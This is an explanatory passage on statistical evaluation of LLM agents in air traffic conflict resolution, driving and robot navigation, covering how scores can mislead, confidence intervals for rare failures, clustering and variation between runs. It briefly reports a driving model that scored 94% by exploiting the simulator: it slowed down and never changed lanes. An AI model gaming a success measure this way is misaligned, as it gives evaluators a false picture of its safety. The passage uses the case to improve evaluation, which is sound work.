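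Ending a run early also affects other measurements. Sharifi and colleagues found that their drones had shorter average flight times before the extra training than after it, mainly because near mid-air collisions had cut many runs short.

### What the log adds to the score

Someone has to read the log to tell whether a score of 0 or −1 came from a slow agent, an agent that misread the traffic, or a scenario that nobody could have solved. In one Delft run with four aircraft, the Llama3-70B planner assigned one aircraft to 15,500 feet and another to 16,000. It correctly calculated that they would be 500 feet apart, but wrote that this was more than the required 2,000. After the executor carried out the plan, the monitoring tool reported two aircraft still in conflict, but the verifier reported that no conflicts remained.

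In this run, the planner compared two numbers incorrectly, and the verifier, which was there to catch such mistakes, contradicted the report it had just received. A few lines of ordinary code could have prevented both errors, though the score alone wouldn't show this. The code would compare every planned altitude with the others and keep the run from ending while any conflicts were still listed.

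Some GPT-4o failures had different causes. In one, the planner decided that an aircraft descending through 27,800 feet should maintain that altitude, but the executor sent the commands for two other aircraft and skipped this one. The planner's reasoning was fine, and the failure occurred in the handoff between the two agents. In another, a single agent created a new conflict by telling an aircraft to climb to an altitude it had already assigned to a different aircraft.

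Logs record what the model wrote, which may not be what led it to a command. Andriuškevičius and Sun attribute many of Llama3-70B's failures to its small size and its 8,000-token context limit. This is plausible, since the conflicts with four aircraft come close to that limit, but the logs don't prove it. A model's wording can also sound more competent than the decision behind it. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that their models reliably reproduced the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content.

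### Successes that hide poor behaviour

In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two small language models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, drive a car on a simulated highway. At each step the model receives the car's speed and the time to collision in three lanes. It then chooses to change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. An episode counts as a success if the car doesn't collide.

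On one highway, Gemma3-12B succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes, while a conventional network trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 79. But Gemma3-12B never changed lanes, and its speed score was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (20 metres a second) to 1 (30 metres a second). That is an average of about 20.5 metres a second, compared with 26.4 for the trained network. Gemma3-12B mostly slowed down or did nothing, so the other cars pulled ahead and soon hardly any were close enough to hit.

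Anvar and colleagues describe this as exploiting a limitation of the simulator, and note that the prompt specified about 30 metres a second when safe. The prompt also put safety first and allowed slowing down when unsure, so slowing down didn't simply violate the instructions. Either way, the 94% is weak evidence of how Gemma3-12B would handle traffic it could not drop behind. Testing an agent that always chose "slow down" would show how much of the 94% required any judgement. The team could spot the problem because they reported speed and lane changes separately from success.

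Under the Delft rule, an agent can turn an aircraft well away from its course, leave it there, and still score 1, because the scenario files give the aircraft no destination. In the run with three airliners, the agent turned one by 45 degrees and ended the run without turning it back.

A success rate can also include runs with collisions, which a safety test is meant to catch. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) introduces VLN-SAFE, a benchmark for simulated robots that follow written directions through a building. Such a robot normally succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of its goal, even if it hits something on the way. VLN-SAFE separates *clean* successes from *dirty* ones, in which the robot touched something at least once. It tests six navigation systems, only some of which are built on large language models.

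The simulator normally lets a robot that walks into a wall slide along it. Pham and colleagues reran the same 1,839 episodes with sliding switched off, so a robot that hits something stays roughly where it is. Clean successes in the table are the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without contact.

| System | Success, sliding | Successes with contact | Clean successes, sliding | Success, no sliding |
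|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate with sliding on, but three other systems have more clean successes. With sliding off, OmniNav's success rate drops by 36.1 percentage points. Depending on the system, 44% to 91% of dirty successes became failures when sliding was off, compared with 11% to 42% of clean ones. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether sliding was on.

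How the tester detects contact matters as much as the 300-metre threshold does in BlueSky. Some researchers infer a collision when the robot fails to move. With sliding on, a robot that hits a wall usually still moves a little, so this method misses contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes where it occurs. VLN-SAFE uses the simulator's own signal, which marks every forward step the simulator shortened. But this signal doesn't distinguish brushing a door frame from knocking over a lamp.

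An agent can also improve without much change in its success rate. Pham and colleagues built a simple guard that blocks forward steps likely to end in contact. With sliding on, the guard changed the success rates of four systems by less than one percentage point but removed 58% to 88% of the steps that ended in contact.

### What to record beside success

The *smallest separation* in a run shows how narrow a success was, or how bad a failure. Aircraft need to be either 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the raw distance in metres is a poor measure. It's better to divide the horizontal distance by 5 miles and the vertical distance by 1,000 feet, and take the larger result at each moment. The smallest separation is the lowest value this reaches for any pair during the run. A value of 1 or more means that no pair lost separation. An aircraft that passes 980 feet directly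 overhead gets 0.98, and one that misses by 350 metres at the same altitude gets 0.04. The second case is more dangerous and gets the worse score, which it wouldn't if distance were measured in metres.

A graded measure can also change how an agent behaves if it learns from the score. In the NASA project, Xue and colleagues at first penalised every loss of separation equally and added a penalty for turning. When a loss of separation looked unavoidable, their model often flew straight on, because turning would only have increased the total penalty. They then made the penalty for a loss of separation smaller the farther apart the aircraft would pass, so that turning away could still improve the score.

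The *number of commands* matters because a controller must say each one over the radio and a pilot must carry it out. A run with one command and a run with eight both score 1 under the Delft rule, and a few of the GPT-4o runs took more than seven. The size of the manoeuvres also matters. Xue and colleagues penalise a 45-degree turn by about 0.012 points and a loss of separation by 0.6 to 1, so their model should avoid needless turns but still turn whenever that prevents a loss of separation.

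*Delay* should be reported as both the simulated time from the start until the first command that helps and the real time the model spent computing. Readers can then estimate how the agent would have done under a different latency rule.

*New conflicts created* are the pairs that appear in the conflict list after a command and weren't there before. One Delft planner sent two aircraft up to 36,200 feet at the same time. It explained how each would be clear of the others, but not whether the two would be clear of each other. If an agent creates a conflict like this and then resolves it, the run still scores 1, although in busier airspace there might have been no room to fix the mistake. Researchers should count how long each problem lasts as well as how many there are. In VLN-SAFE without sliding, the guard cut OmniNav's steps with contact from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but the number of separate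 contacts rose from 3.36 to 6.27 because the robot bumped into things briefly instead of pushing against one wall.

Some aspects of an agent's performance need a human judge. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to assess its agent roughly as NATS, the British air traffic service, assesses trainee controllers. Besides safety, the assessment covers planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors and clear phraseology. Instructors also review whether they would accept the agent's solutions in practice.

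## What 119 successes in 120 cases show

Andriuškevičius and Sun report the outcomes of all 960 runs in one table.

| Model | Configuration | Collision | Loss of separation | Resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One agent | 4 | 4 | 112 | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | One agent, library | 0 | 1 | 119 | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | Three agents | 4 | 0 | 116 | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o | Three agents, library | 4 | 0 | 116 | 96.7% |
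| Llama3-70B | One agent | 13 | 45 | 62 | 51.7% |
| Llama3-70B | One agent, library | 6 | 23 | 91 | 75.8% |
| Llama3-70B | Three agents | 2 | 3 | 115 | 95.8% |
| Llama3-70B | Three agents, library | 2 | 3 | 115 | 95.8% |

The success rate doesn't separate collisions from other failures. With three agents, GPT-4o resolved one more conflict than Llama3-70B, but all four of GPT-4o's failures were collisions, compared with two of Llama3-70B's. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

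The best configuration failed once in 120 runs, or 0.83% of the time. Its true failure rate, meaning the share of scenarios it would fail if the program kept generating them forever, could be quite different. Suppose an agent fails 3% of the time and each run is independent. The chance of no failures in 120 runs is 0.97¹²⁰ = 2.6%, and the chance of exactly one is 120 × 0.03 × 0.97¹¹⁹ = 9.6%. So an agent that fails 3% of the time would score 119 or better about one time in eight.

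### Four intervals for one failure in 120

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Several methods exist, and their results differ most when failures are rare. Below, *n* is the number of runs (120), *k* is the number of failures (1), *p* is the true failure rate, and *p̂* = *k*/*n* is the observed failure rate.

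The *normal approximation* is the formula in most introductory textbooks:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The square root is the *standard error*, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies from test to test. Here it is √(0.00833 × 0.99167/120) = 0.0083, so the interval is 0.0083 ± 0.0163, or −0.8% to 2.5%. The lower limit is impossible, since a failure rate can't be negative. The formula produces it by assuming that the possible results follow a symmetrical bell curve, when a rate this close to zero has much more room above it than below.

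Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, also uses the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. For each possible true rate *p*, it works out what the standard error would be *if that rate were true*, and keeps *p* if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits are the solutions of (*p̂* − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *z* = 1.96, they are

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

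For one failure in 120, this is (2.921 ± 2.738)/123.84, or 0.15% to 4.6%.

Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. The upper limit is the rate at which a result this good, with one failure or none, would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁰ + 120*p*(1 − *p*)¹¹⁹ = 0.025

The solution is *p* = 4.6%. The lower limit is the failure rate at which the probability of one or more failures is 2.5%, so 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁰ = 0.025 and *p* = 0.02%.

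A Bayesian calculation starts with a *prior*, the plausibility of each failure rate before the test, and updates it with the result. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the updated distribution after *k* failures in *n* cases is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), which here is Beta(2, 120). Its average is 2/122, or about 1.6%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.20% to 4.5%.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
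|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.8% | 2.5% |
| Wilson | 0.15% | 4.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.02% | 4.6% |
| Beta distribution, uniform prior | 0.20% | 4.5% |

The last three methods give nearly the same upper limit on the failure rate, which is the limit that matters most for safety. An agent that fails in about one of every 22 conflicts could still fail only once in 120 cases.

Under the Beta distribution, the probability that the agent is at least 99% reliable, meaning that its failure rate is 1% or less, is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰ × (1 + 1.2) = 34%. So anyone who started with no opinion about the agent should still think it is probably less than 99% reliable. Someone who already had good evidence for the agent could start from a more favourable prior and get a higher probability, but would have to defend that prior.

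### How the methods do in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such methods on simulated results, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate, and repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

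With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average varies, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson's method and the Bayesian method did well even in the smallest tests. Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

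The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over success rates from 0 to 100%, and the normal approximation does much worse when failures are rare. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the test has 120 runs. The agent has a 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30% chance of not failing at all, in which case the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. The interval also misses if there are six or more failures, which is unlikely. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 70% of the time, while Wilson's interval contains it about 97% of the time.

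Bowyer and colleagues also show when the normal approximation gives impossible limits. With 120 runs, the lower limit for the failure rate is negative if the observed rate is above zero but below 1/(1 + 120/1.96²) = 3.1%, which means one, two or three failures. They found both impossible limits and zero-width intervals in real results from a tool-use test with only 20 questions.

They deliberately do not name a number of cases above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the situation. They advise using the better methods everywhere, since these take no more effort and do no worse on large tests. For the Delft result, the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson hardly matters, because their upper limits are 4.57% and 4.56%.

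### No collisions in 120 runs

The best configuration had no collisions, but its true collision rate could still be above zero. A simple formula gives an upper limit for that rate.

If the true collision rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

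For *n* = 120, this is 2.47%, so 120 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as about one scenario in 40.

The *rule of three* is a quick way to approximate *p*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For 120 runs, *p* is about 3/120 = 2.5%.

| Runs without an event | Exact bound | Rule of three | In the Delft study |
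|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% | One combination of features |
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% | The preliminary test |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | One type of conflict |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | One number of aircraft |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2.5% | The whole set |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | |

This one-sided bound puts the whole 5% error probability on the upper side, whereas the intervals above put 2.5% on each side. The same kind of bound for one failure in 120 is 3.9%. The best configuration's results are therefore compatible with a collision rate of up to 2.5% and an overall failure rate of up to 3.9%.

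The true collision rate may be far lower than the bound. But an agent that collides in 1% of scenarios would have a 30% chance of completing all 120 without a collision, and one that collides in 0.5% would have a 55% chance. The test therefore does little to distinguish such agents from one that never collides.

Halving the bound takes twice as many runs. Bowyer and colleagues explain that many specialised tests are small because experts have to write the questions. For example, one set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated 2 million dollars. A short program generated the Delft scenarios and could have produced 3,000 as easily as 120, so most of the cost of a larger test would come from running the agents.

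### What the smaller groups show

The Delft study also breaks the results down by number of aircraft, type of conflict, and whether any aircraft climb or descend. Each group has fewer cases than the whole set, so its result is less certain.

Andriuškevičius and Sun report that the GPT-4o agents resolved every conflict between two or three aircraft and failed only with four. All eight failures of the single agent without the library were therefore among the 40 scenarios with four aircraft. Its success rate was 93.3% overall, 100% with two or three aircraft, and 80% (32 out of 40) with four. Wilson's interval for its failure rate in those 40 scenarios is 10.5% to 34.8%.

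The best configuration failed in one of the 40 scenarios with four aircraft, or 2.5%, with an interval from 0.4% to 12.9%. Every GPT-4o configuration resolved the other 80 scenarios, so they provide little evidence of how the best one would handle harder scenarios. For conflicts between four aircraft, "39 out of 40" describes the evidence better than "119 out of 120".

Andriuškevičius and Sun find that parallel conflicts were the hardest, especially for the single Llama3-70B agent, but see no other clear pattern. With 30 scenarios per conflict type, they could have missed even a fairly large difference between the other types. For example, if an agent resolves 15 of the 30 scenarios of one type, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 33% to 67%.

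If the set is balanced, each of the 24 combinations of aircraft number, conflict type and vertical movement has only five scenarios. An agent that resolves all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on that combination. Suppose an agent fails half the time when four aircraft are in a parallel conflict with climbs or descents, and never fails otherwise. Its chance of failing at most once in those five scenarios, and so scoring 119 or 120 on the whole set, is 6/32, or 19%.

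The study's preliminary test had only 12 scenarios, one for each conflict type and number of aircraft. The team used it to choose among five models at five sampling temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, single GPT-4o and Llama3-70B agents without the library each resolved 10 of the 12. On the full set, at the same temperature, GPT-4o resolved 112 and Llama3-70B resolved 62. The smaller test was enough to eliminate some much weaker models but did not show this difference.

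### Which scenarios the interval covers

A confidence interval applies to scenarios outside the test only if the test scenarios are a fair sample of them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which examines what a test score can support, distinguishes the error measured on a test set from the error to expect on new cases. Inferring the error on new cases from the measured error requires, among other things, that the test data are independent of the model and that there are enough of them. A larger test set helps only with the second condition. The best Delft agent had notes on past conflicts, so whether its test was independent depends on where those notes came from.

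*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without clear evidence that they differ on the wider population.

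For the Delft set, benchmark accuracy is the share of these 120 scenarios that the agent would resolve on average if it attempted them repeatedly. The only uncertainty is that the agent might do better or worse on another attempt at the same scenario. If it always did the same thing in a given scenario, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 119/120, and no interval would be needed.

The intervals above are for generalized accuracy, and the natural population is every scenario the Delft program could generate. The intervals don't cover near misses, scenarios with five aircraft, bad weather, or a pilot who doesn't respond. If researchers remove scenarios that fail a check, such as the do-nothing run, the population shrinks to the scenarios that would pass.

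The program makes a fixed number of scenarios of each kind, so they are not drawn entirely at random, and some kinds are harder than others. The bound for zero events still holds. If scenario *i* has failure probability *pᵢ*, the chance of no failures is the product of the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). That product is never larger than (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ, where *p̄* is the average failure probability. A record with no failures is therefore at least as strong evidence about the average as the formula implies.

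An agent's overall success rate depends on the mix of scenarios in the set. The single GPT-4o agent without the library failed 20% of the conflicts between four aircraft and none of the others. A third of the conflicts in the Delft set involve four aircraft, so the agent's overall failure rate is 6.7%. If only a tenth involved four aircraft, its expected failure rate would be about 2%.

The sampling argument is different for scenarios that people pick by hand. An instructor might write 120 scenarios to cover everything in a training syllabus. If passing the syllabus is all that matters, the list is the whole population and needs no sampling interval. If the instructor wants to know how the agent would do in other traffic, the formulas still produce an interval, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for that traffic, because the instructor didn't draw the scenarios from it at random.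 They may be much harder than ordinary traffic, or they may leave out situations that nobody thought of. Any conclusion about other traffic then has to rest on what the scenarios have in common with it.

The preliminary Delft test shows that a perfect score on a small set of scenarios can be badly misleading. At a temperature of 1.2, Llama3-70B resolved all 12 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 22% on its failure rate. On the full set at the same temperature, it resolved only 35 of 120, a failure rate of 71%. With a success rate of 35/120, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 1 in 2.6 million.

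The preliminary scenarios were all level, while half of the full set has climbs and descents, but this difference doesn't seem to be enough to explain the gap in success rates. Even if all 35 successes were among the 60 level scenarios, the success rate there would be 58%, and the chance of 12 successes in a row would be only about 1 in 640. Andriuškevičius and Sun call the result an anomaly. They tried 25 combinations of model and temperature, which made a lucky result more likely, so this may have been one. The 12 scenarios may also have been easier in some other way. Either way, testing the temperature again on the larger set was a good decision.

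### When 120 scenarios count for fewer

The formulas above treat every scenario as separate evidence, so they overstate the strength of the evidence if many scenarios are versions of the same problem. Statisticians call this kind of grouping *clustering*. A typical example is a reading test with several questions about each passage, where someone who misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong.

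Much of what varies between the Delft scenarios has little to do with the conflict. Moving a whole scenario to another continent or turning it by 90 degrees leaves the aircraft in the same positions relative to one another. Scenarios with two level aircraft flying head-on differ mainly in the aircraft's speeds and in how much time is left. An agent that habitually sends one of the two up 2,000 feet will probably resolve every scenario of this kind, so a fifth success adds little evidence to the first four.

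A common way to adjust for this is to calculate an *effective sample size*:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of scenarios in each cluster, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The Delft set could be 24 clusters of five. The values in the last column below are only rough approximations, because they come from using the effective size in the formula for zero events.

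| Similarity within clusters (*ρ*) | Effective number of scenarios | Bound for zero collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 67 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 24 | 11.7% |

Whether to make this adjustment depends again on the population. It isn't needed for estimating how the agent would do on more scenarios from the same program, because the 24 combinations are the whole list and the test includes all of them in the right proportions. But if the aim is to estimate how the agent would handle conflicts in general, the combinations are a small sample of the many ways aircraft can meet, and the 120 scenarios give less information than 120 independent ones would.

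The GPT-4o failures were not spread evenly. All eight failures of the single agent without the library involved four aircraft, which would have a chance of about 1 in 11,000 if the failures were scattered at random over the 120 scenarios.

A single failure, though, is too little data to show how strong the clustering is. One standard correction adjusts the standard error for how much results in the same cluster vary together. For the best configuration, with 24 clusters of five, it lowers the standard error from 0.83 to 0.82 percentage points. The result looks slightly more certain because the other four results in the failure's cluster are successes.

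Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also does badly in simulations of small tests. Only one of the methods they compared on clustered questions, a Bayesian method that models the clusters explicitly, had the right coverage at every test size. That method still needs an assumption about how similar the results within a cluster are likely to be, and with only one failure, its result depends heavily on that assumption.

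The other seven configurations could help, since they attempted the same scenarios. Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability together. It requires more assumptions than a simple average, but fitted to the results of every Delft run, it could show which scenarios are hard and what they have in common. What they have in common may not match the researchers' categories. When NIST applied the method to 22 language models on a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

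Clustering also affects how best to enlarge a test. Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and the test can be expanded to 600 runs. Generating 25 scenarios for each of the same 24 combinations gives an effective sample size of 600/13, or about 46, only slightly more than the 40 from the original 120 scenarios. Using 120 different kinds of conflict, with five scenarios each, gives 600/3, or 200.

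## Running the same scenario more than once

Andriuškevičius and Sun ran each configuration once on each of the 120 scenarios. The best one failed in one scenario, but a single run can't show whether it would fail there every time or failed by chance. It might also fail in some of the other 119 scenarios if they were run again.

### Why the outcome can change

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before picking, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the sampling temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to order an altitude change and, at a temperature of 1, gives "climb" a 70% chance and "descend" 30%. The odds in favor of "climb" are 2.33 to 1. At 0.3, the temperature at which the single GPT-4o agent resolved 112 Delft scenarios,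 they become 2.33^3.33, or about 17 to 1. The agent would still order a descent in about one run in 18, and the rest of that run could go quite differently.

The same prompt often gets different answers even at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digit of a sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference that small can change which one the software picks.

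In a paper that Willison (2025) describes on his blog, the company Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between repeated runs mainly to changes in batch size. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic. Researchers who use a hosted model can't control how many other people are using it. A common alternative explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

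The simulator can also make runs of the same scenario differ. If its clock keeps running while the model computes, two head-on airliners will be about half a nautical mile closer together when a reply takes two seconds longer. The next conflict report then contains different numbers, so even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may respond differently.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the model's randomness from tests of agents that do office tasks and browse the web on a desktop computer. They set the temperature to 0 and used software whose results don't depend on the batch size. With these settings, one model, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded in 29.0% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 20.5% of tasks. The two figures would be equal if every run of a task had the same outcome.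 Small differences in the desktop environment presumably accounted for much of the gap.

With cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of three runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three times fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. The share for another model, Kimi 2.5, hardly changed.

In a collision test, researchers could separate these causes by replaying a recorded list of commands at the same simulated times. If the flights differ, the simulator is causing the variation. Otherwise, they can send a recorded prompt to the model several times and compare the replies.

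### What 60,000 coding runs show

The largest measurement of this variation comes from coding rather than collision avoidance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems in which automated tests decide whether a fix works. They tested three models, each with two *scaffolds* (programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures, one of them 0. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

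Over ten passes through the set, each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with one scaffold solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst pass and 26.4% in its best, so a team that ran it once could have reported either figure.

Lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and it increased the spread for four. It also changed how well some of them performed. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. Researchers who choose 0 to make a test repeatable may therefore test a worse agent and still not get repeatable results.

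Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview with that scaffold, the median position of this token was 5th at the model's usual temperature and 56th at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

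The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points probably doesn't apply directly to the Delft test. Coding runs are long, with up to 500 tool calls under one of the scaffolds, so they have many more chances to diverge than a run with a few altitude changes. The coding agents also solved only 16% to 64% of their tasks, and scores vary less near 100%. If an agent had a 119/120 chance of resolving each Delft scenario, the standard deviation of its score would be 0.83 points, or about one scenario. However, one wrong command can cause a collision even in a short run.

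### Succeeding at least once or every time

Repeated runs allow two further measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs of the same scenario succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *q*, *pass@k* is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ and *pass^k* is *q*ᵏ. Both are averaged over all scenarios.

Nobody knows *q* exactly, so researchers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs. The estimators use every possible choice of *k* runs from the *m*. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, they are

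pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 46.7%. pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must therefore include a success. Cubing the success rate gives a pass^3 estimate of 0.8³ = 51.2%, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that this method's estimates are too high on average. A success rate that is too high by chance raises the cube more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

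The calculation must be done for each scenario before averaging. The results for DeepSWE-preview with the second scaffold show how much this order matters. The first and last rows below are hypothetical agents with the same average success rate.

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same chance of success | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
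| Every task always succeeds or always fails | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and discard the bad ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the rules reliably gave a better program than a single attempt did.

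An air traffic agent gets no second attempt after a collision, so pass@10 can badly misrepresent its safety. An agent that collides in nine runs and succeeds in the tenth has an estimated pass@10 of 100%, but its pass^10 is 0%. The difference can be large for capable agents too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that an agent using GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

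An air traffic agent could still benefit from several attempts if it tried them in a simulator and sent only a plan that worked there. The simulator trials would then be part of the configuration, and pass^k would be the right measure for the whole system.

### Two agents that average 99.2%

Suppose an erratic agent resolves each of the 120 scenarios with probability 119/120, independently on each run, while a consistent agent always resolves the same 119 and never the remaining one. Both have an average success rate of 99.2%.

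The erratic agent's pass^10, its chance of resolving a given scenario in all ten runs, is (119/120)¹⁰ = 92.0%. The consistent agent's pass^10 is 119/120, or 99.2%. The erratic agent does better on pass@10, scoring practically 100% compared with the consistent agent's 99.2%.

A single pass with 119 successes out of 120 doesn't show whether an agent is consistent, always failing the same scenario, or erratic, with a 1 in 120 chance of failing each one. The consistent agent always scores 119, and the erratic one does so 37% of the time. A second full pass would almost always distinguish them, because the consistent agent would fail the same scenario again, while the erratic one has only a 1 in 120 chance of doing so. After ten passes, the consistent agent would have ten failures in one scenario, and the erratic one would have about ten, typically spread over nine or ten scenarios.

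The consistent agent has a higher pass^10 but isn't necessarily safer. If real traffic often produces the situation it can't handle, it will fail each time. But its developers can find that situation and repair the agent or leave such conflicts to a human, whereas the erratic agent's failures aren't confined to a particular situation they could avoid.

The Delft study's best configuration could be close to either of these. Andriuškevičius and Sun later resolved the scenario it had failed by improving the prompts, but this changed the configuration, so the later success doesn't show whether the original failure was bad luck.

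### Variation between scenarios and within them

A formula shows how much uncertainty each kind of variation adds. Let *q* again be the agent's probability of resolving a scenario, and suppose researchers draw *N* scenarios at random and run each one *m* times.

Within one scenario, a run counts as 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Averaging *m* independent runs divides this by *m*. Scenarios also differ in difficulty, which adds Var(*q*), the variance of *q* from one scenario to another. Finally, averaging over *N* independent scenarios divides everything by *N*:

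Var(score) = Var(*q*)/*N* + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]/(*Nm*)

E[ ] means the average over all the scenarios that could have been drawn. The first term is the *between-scenario* variance and the second is the *within-scenario* variance. More runs per scenario reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula as part of a framework with several levels, so researchers can repeat the same step when they average over groups of tasks.

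With one run per scenario, the two parts of the variance add up to *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*N*, where *μ* is the average success rate. This is the ordinary binomial variance, so the intervals for 119 successes in 120 cases already include both kinds of variation. Because the total depends only on *μ* and *N*, a single pass can't show how much each part contributes.

Comparing groups of scenarios can partly separate differences between scenarios from variation between runs of the same scenario. The single GPT-4o agent without the library resolved all 80 scenarios with two or three aircraft and 80% of the 40 with four, or 93.3% overall. The variance between these two groups is ⅔ × (1 − 0.933)² + ⅓ × (0.8 − 0.933)² = 0.0089, and the total variance is 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.0622. Differences between scenarios therefore account for at least about a seventh of the variance. The rest could come from other differences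 between scenarios or from variation between runs.

The table below gives the standard errors for the erratic and consistent agents, in percentage points. They are based on the assumption that the consistent agent always fails the same 1 in 120 of the scenarios that the program could generate.

| Test | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| 120 scenarios, one run each | 0.83 | 0.83 |
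| 120 scenarios, ten runs each | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 1,200 scenarios, one run each | 0.26 | 0.26 |

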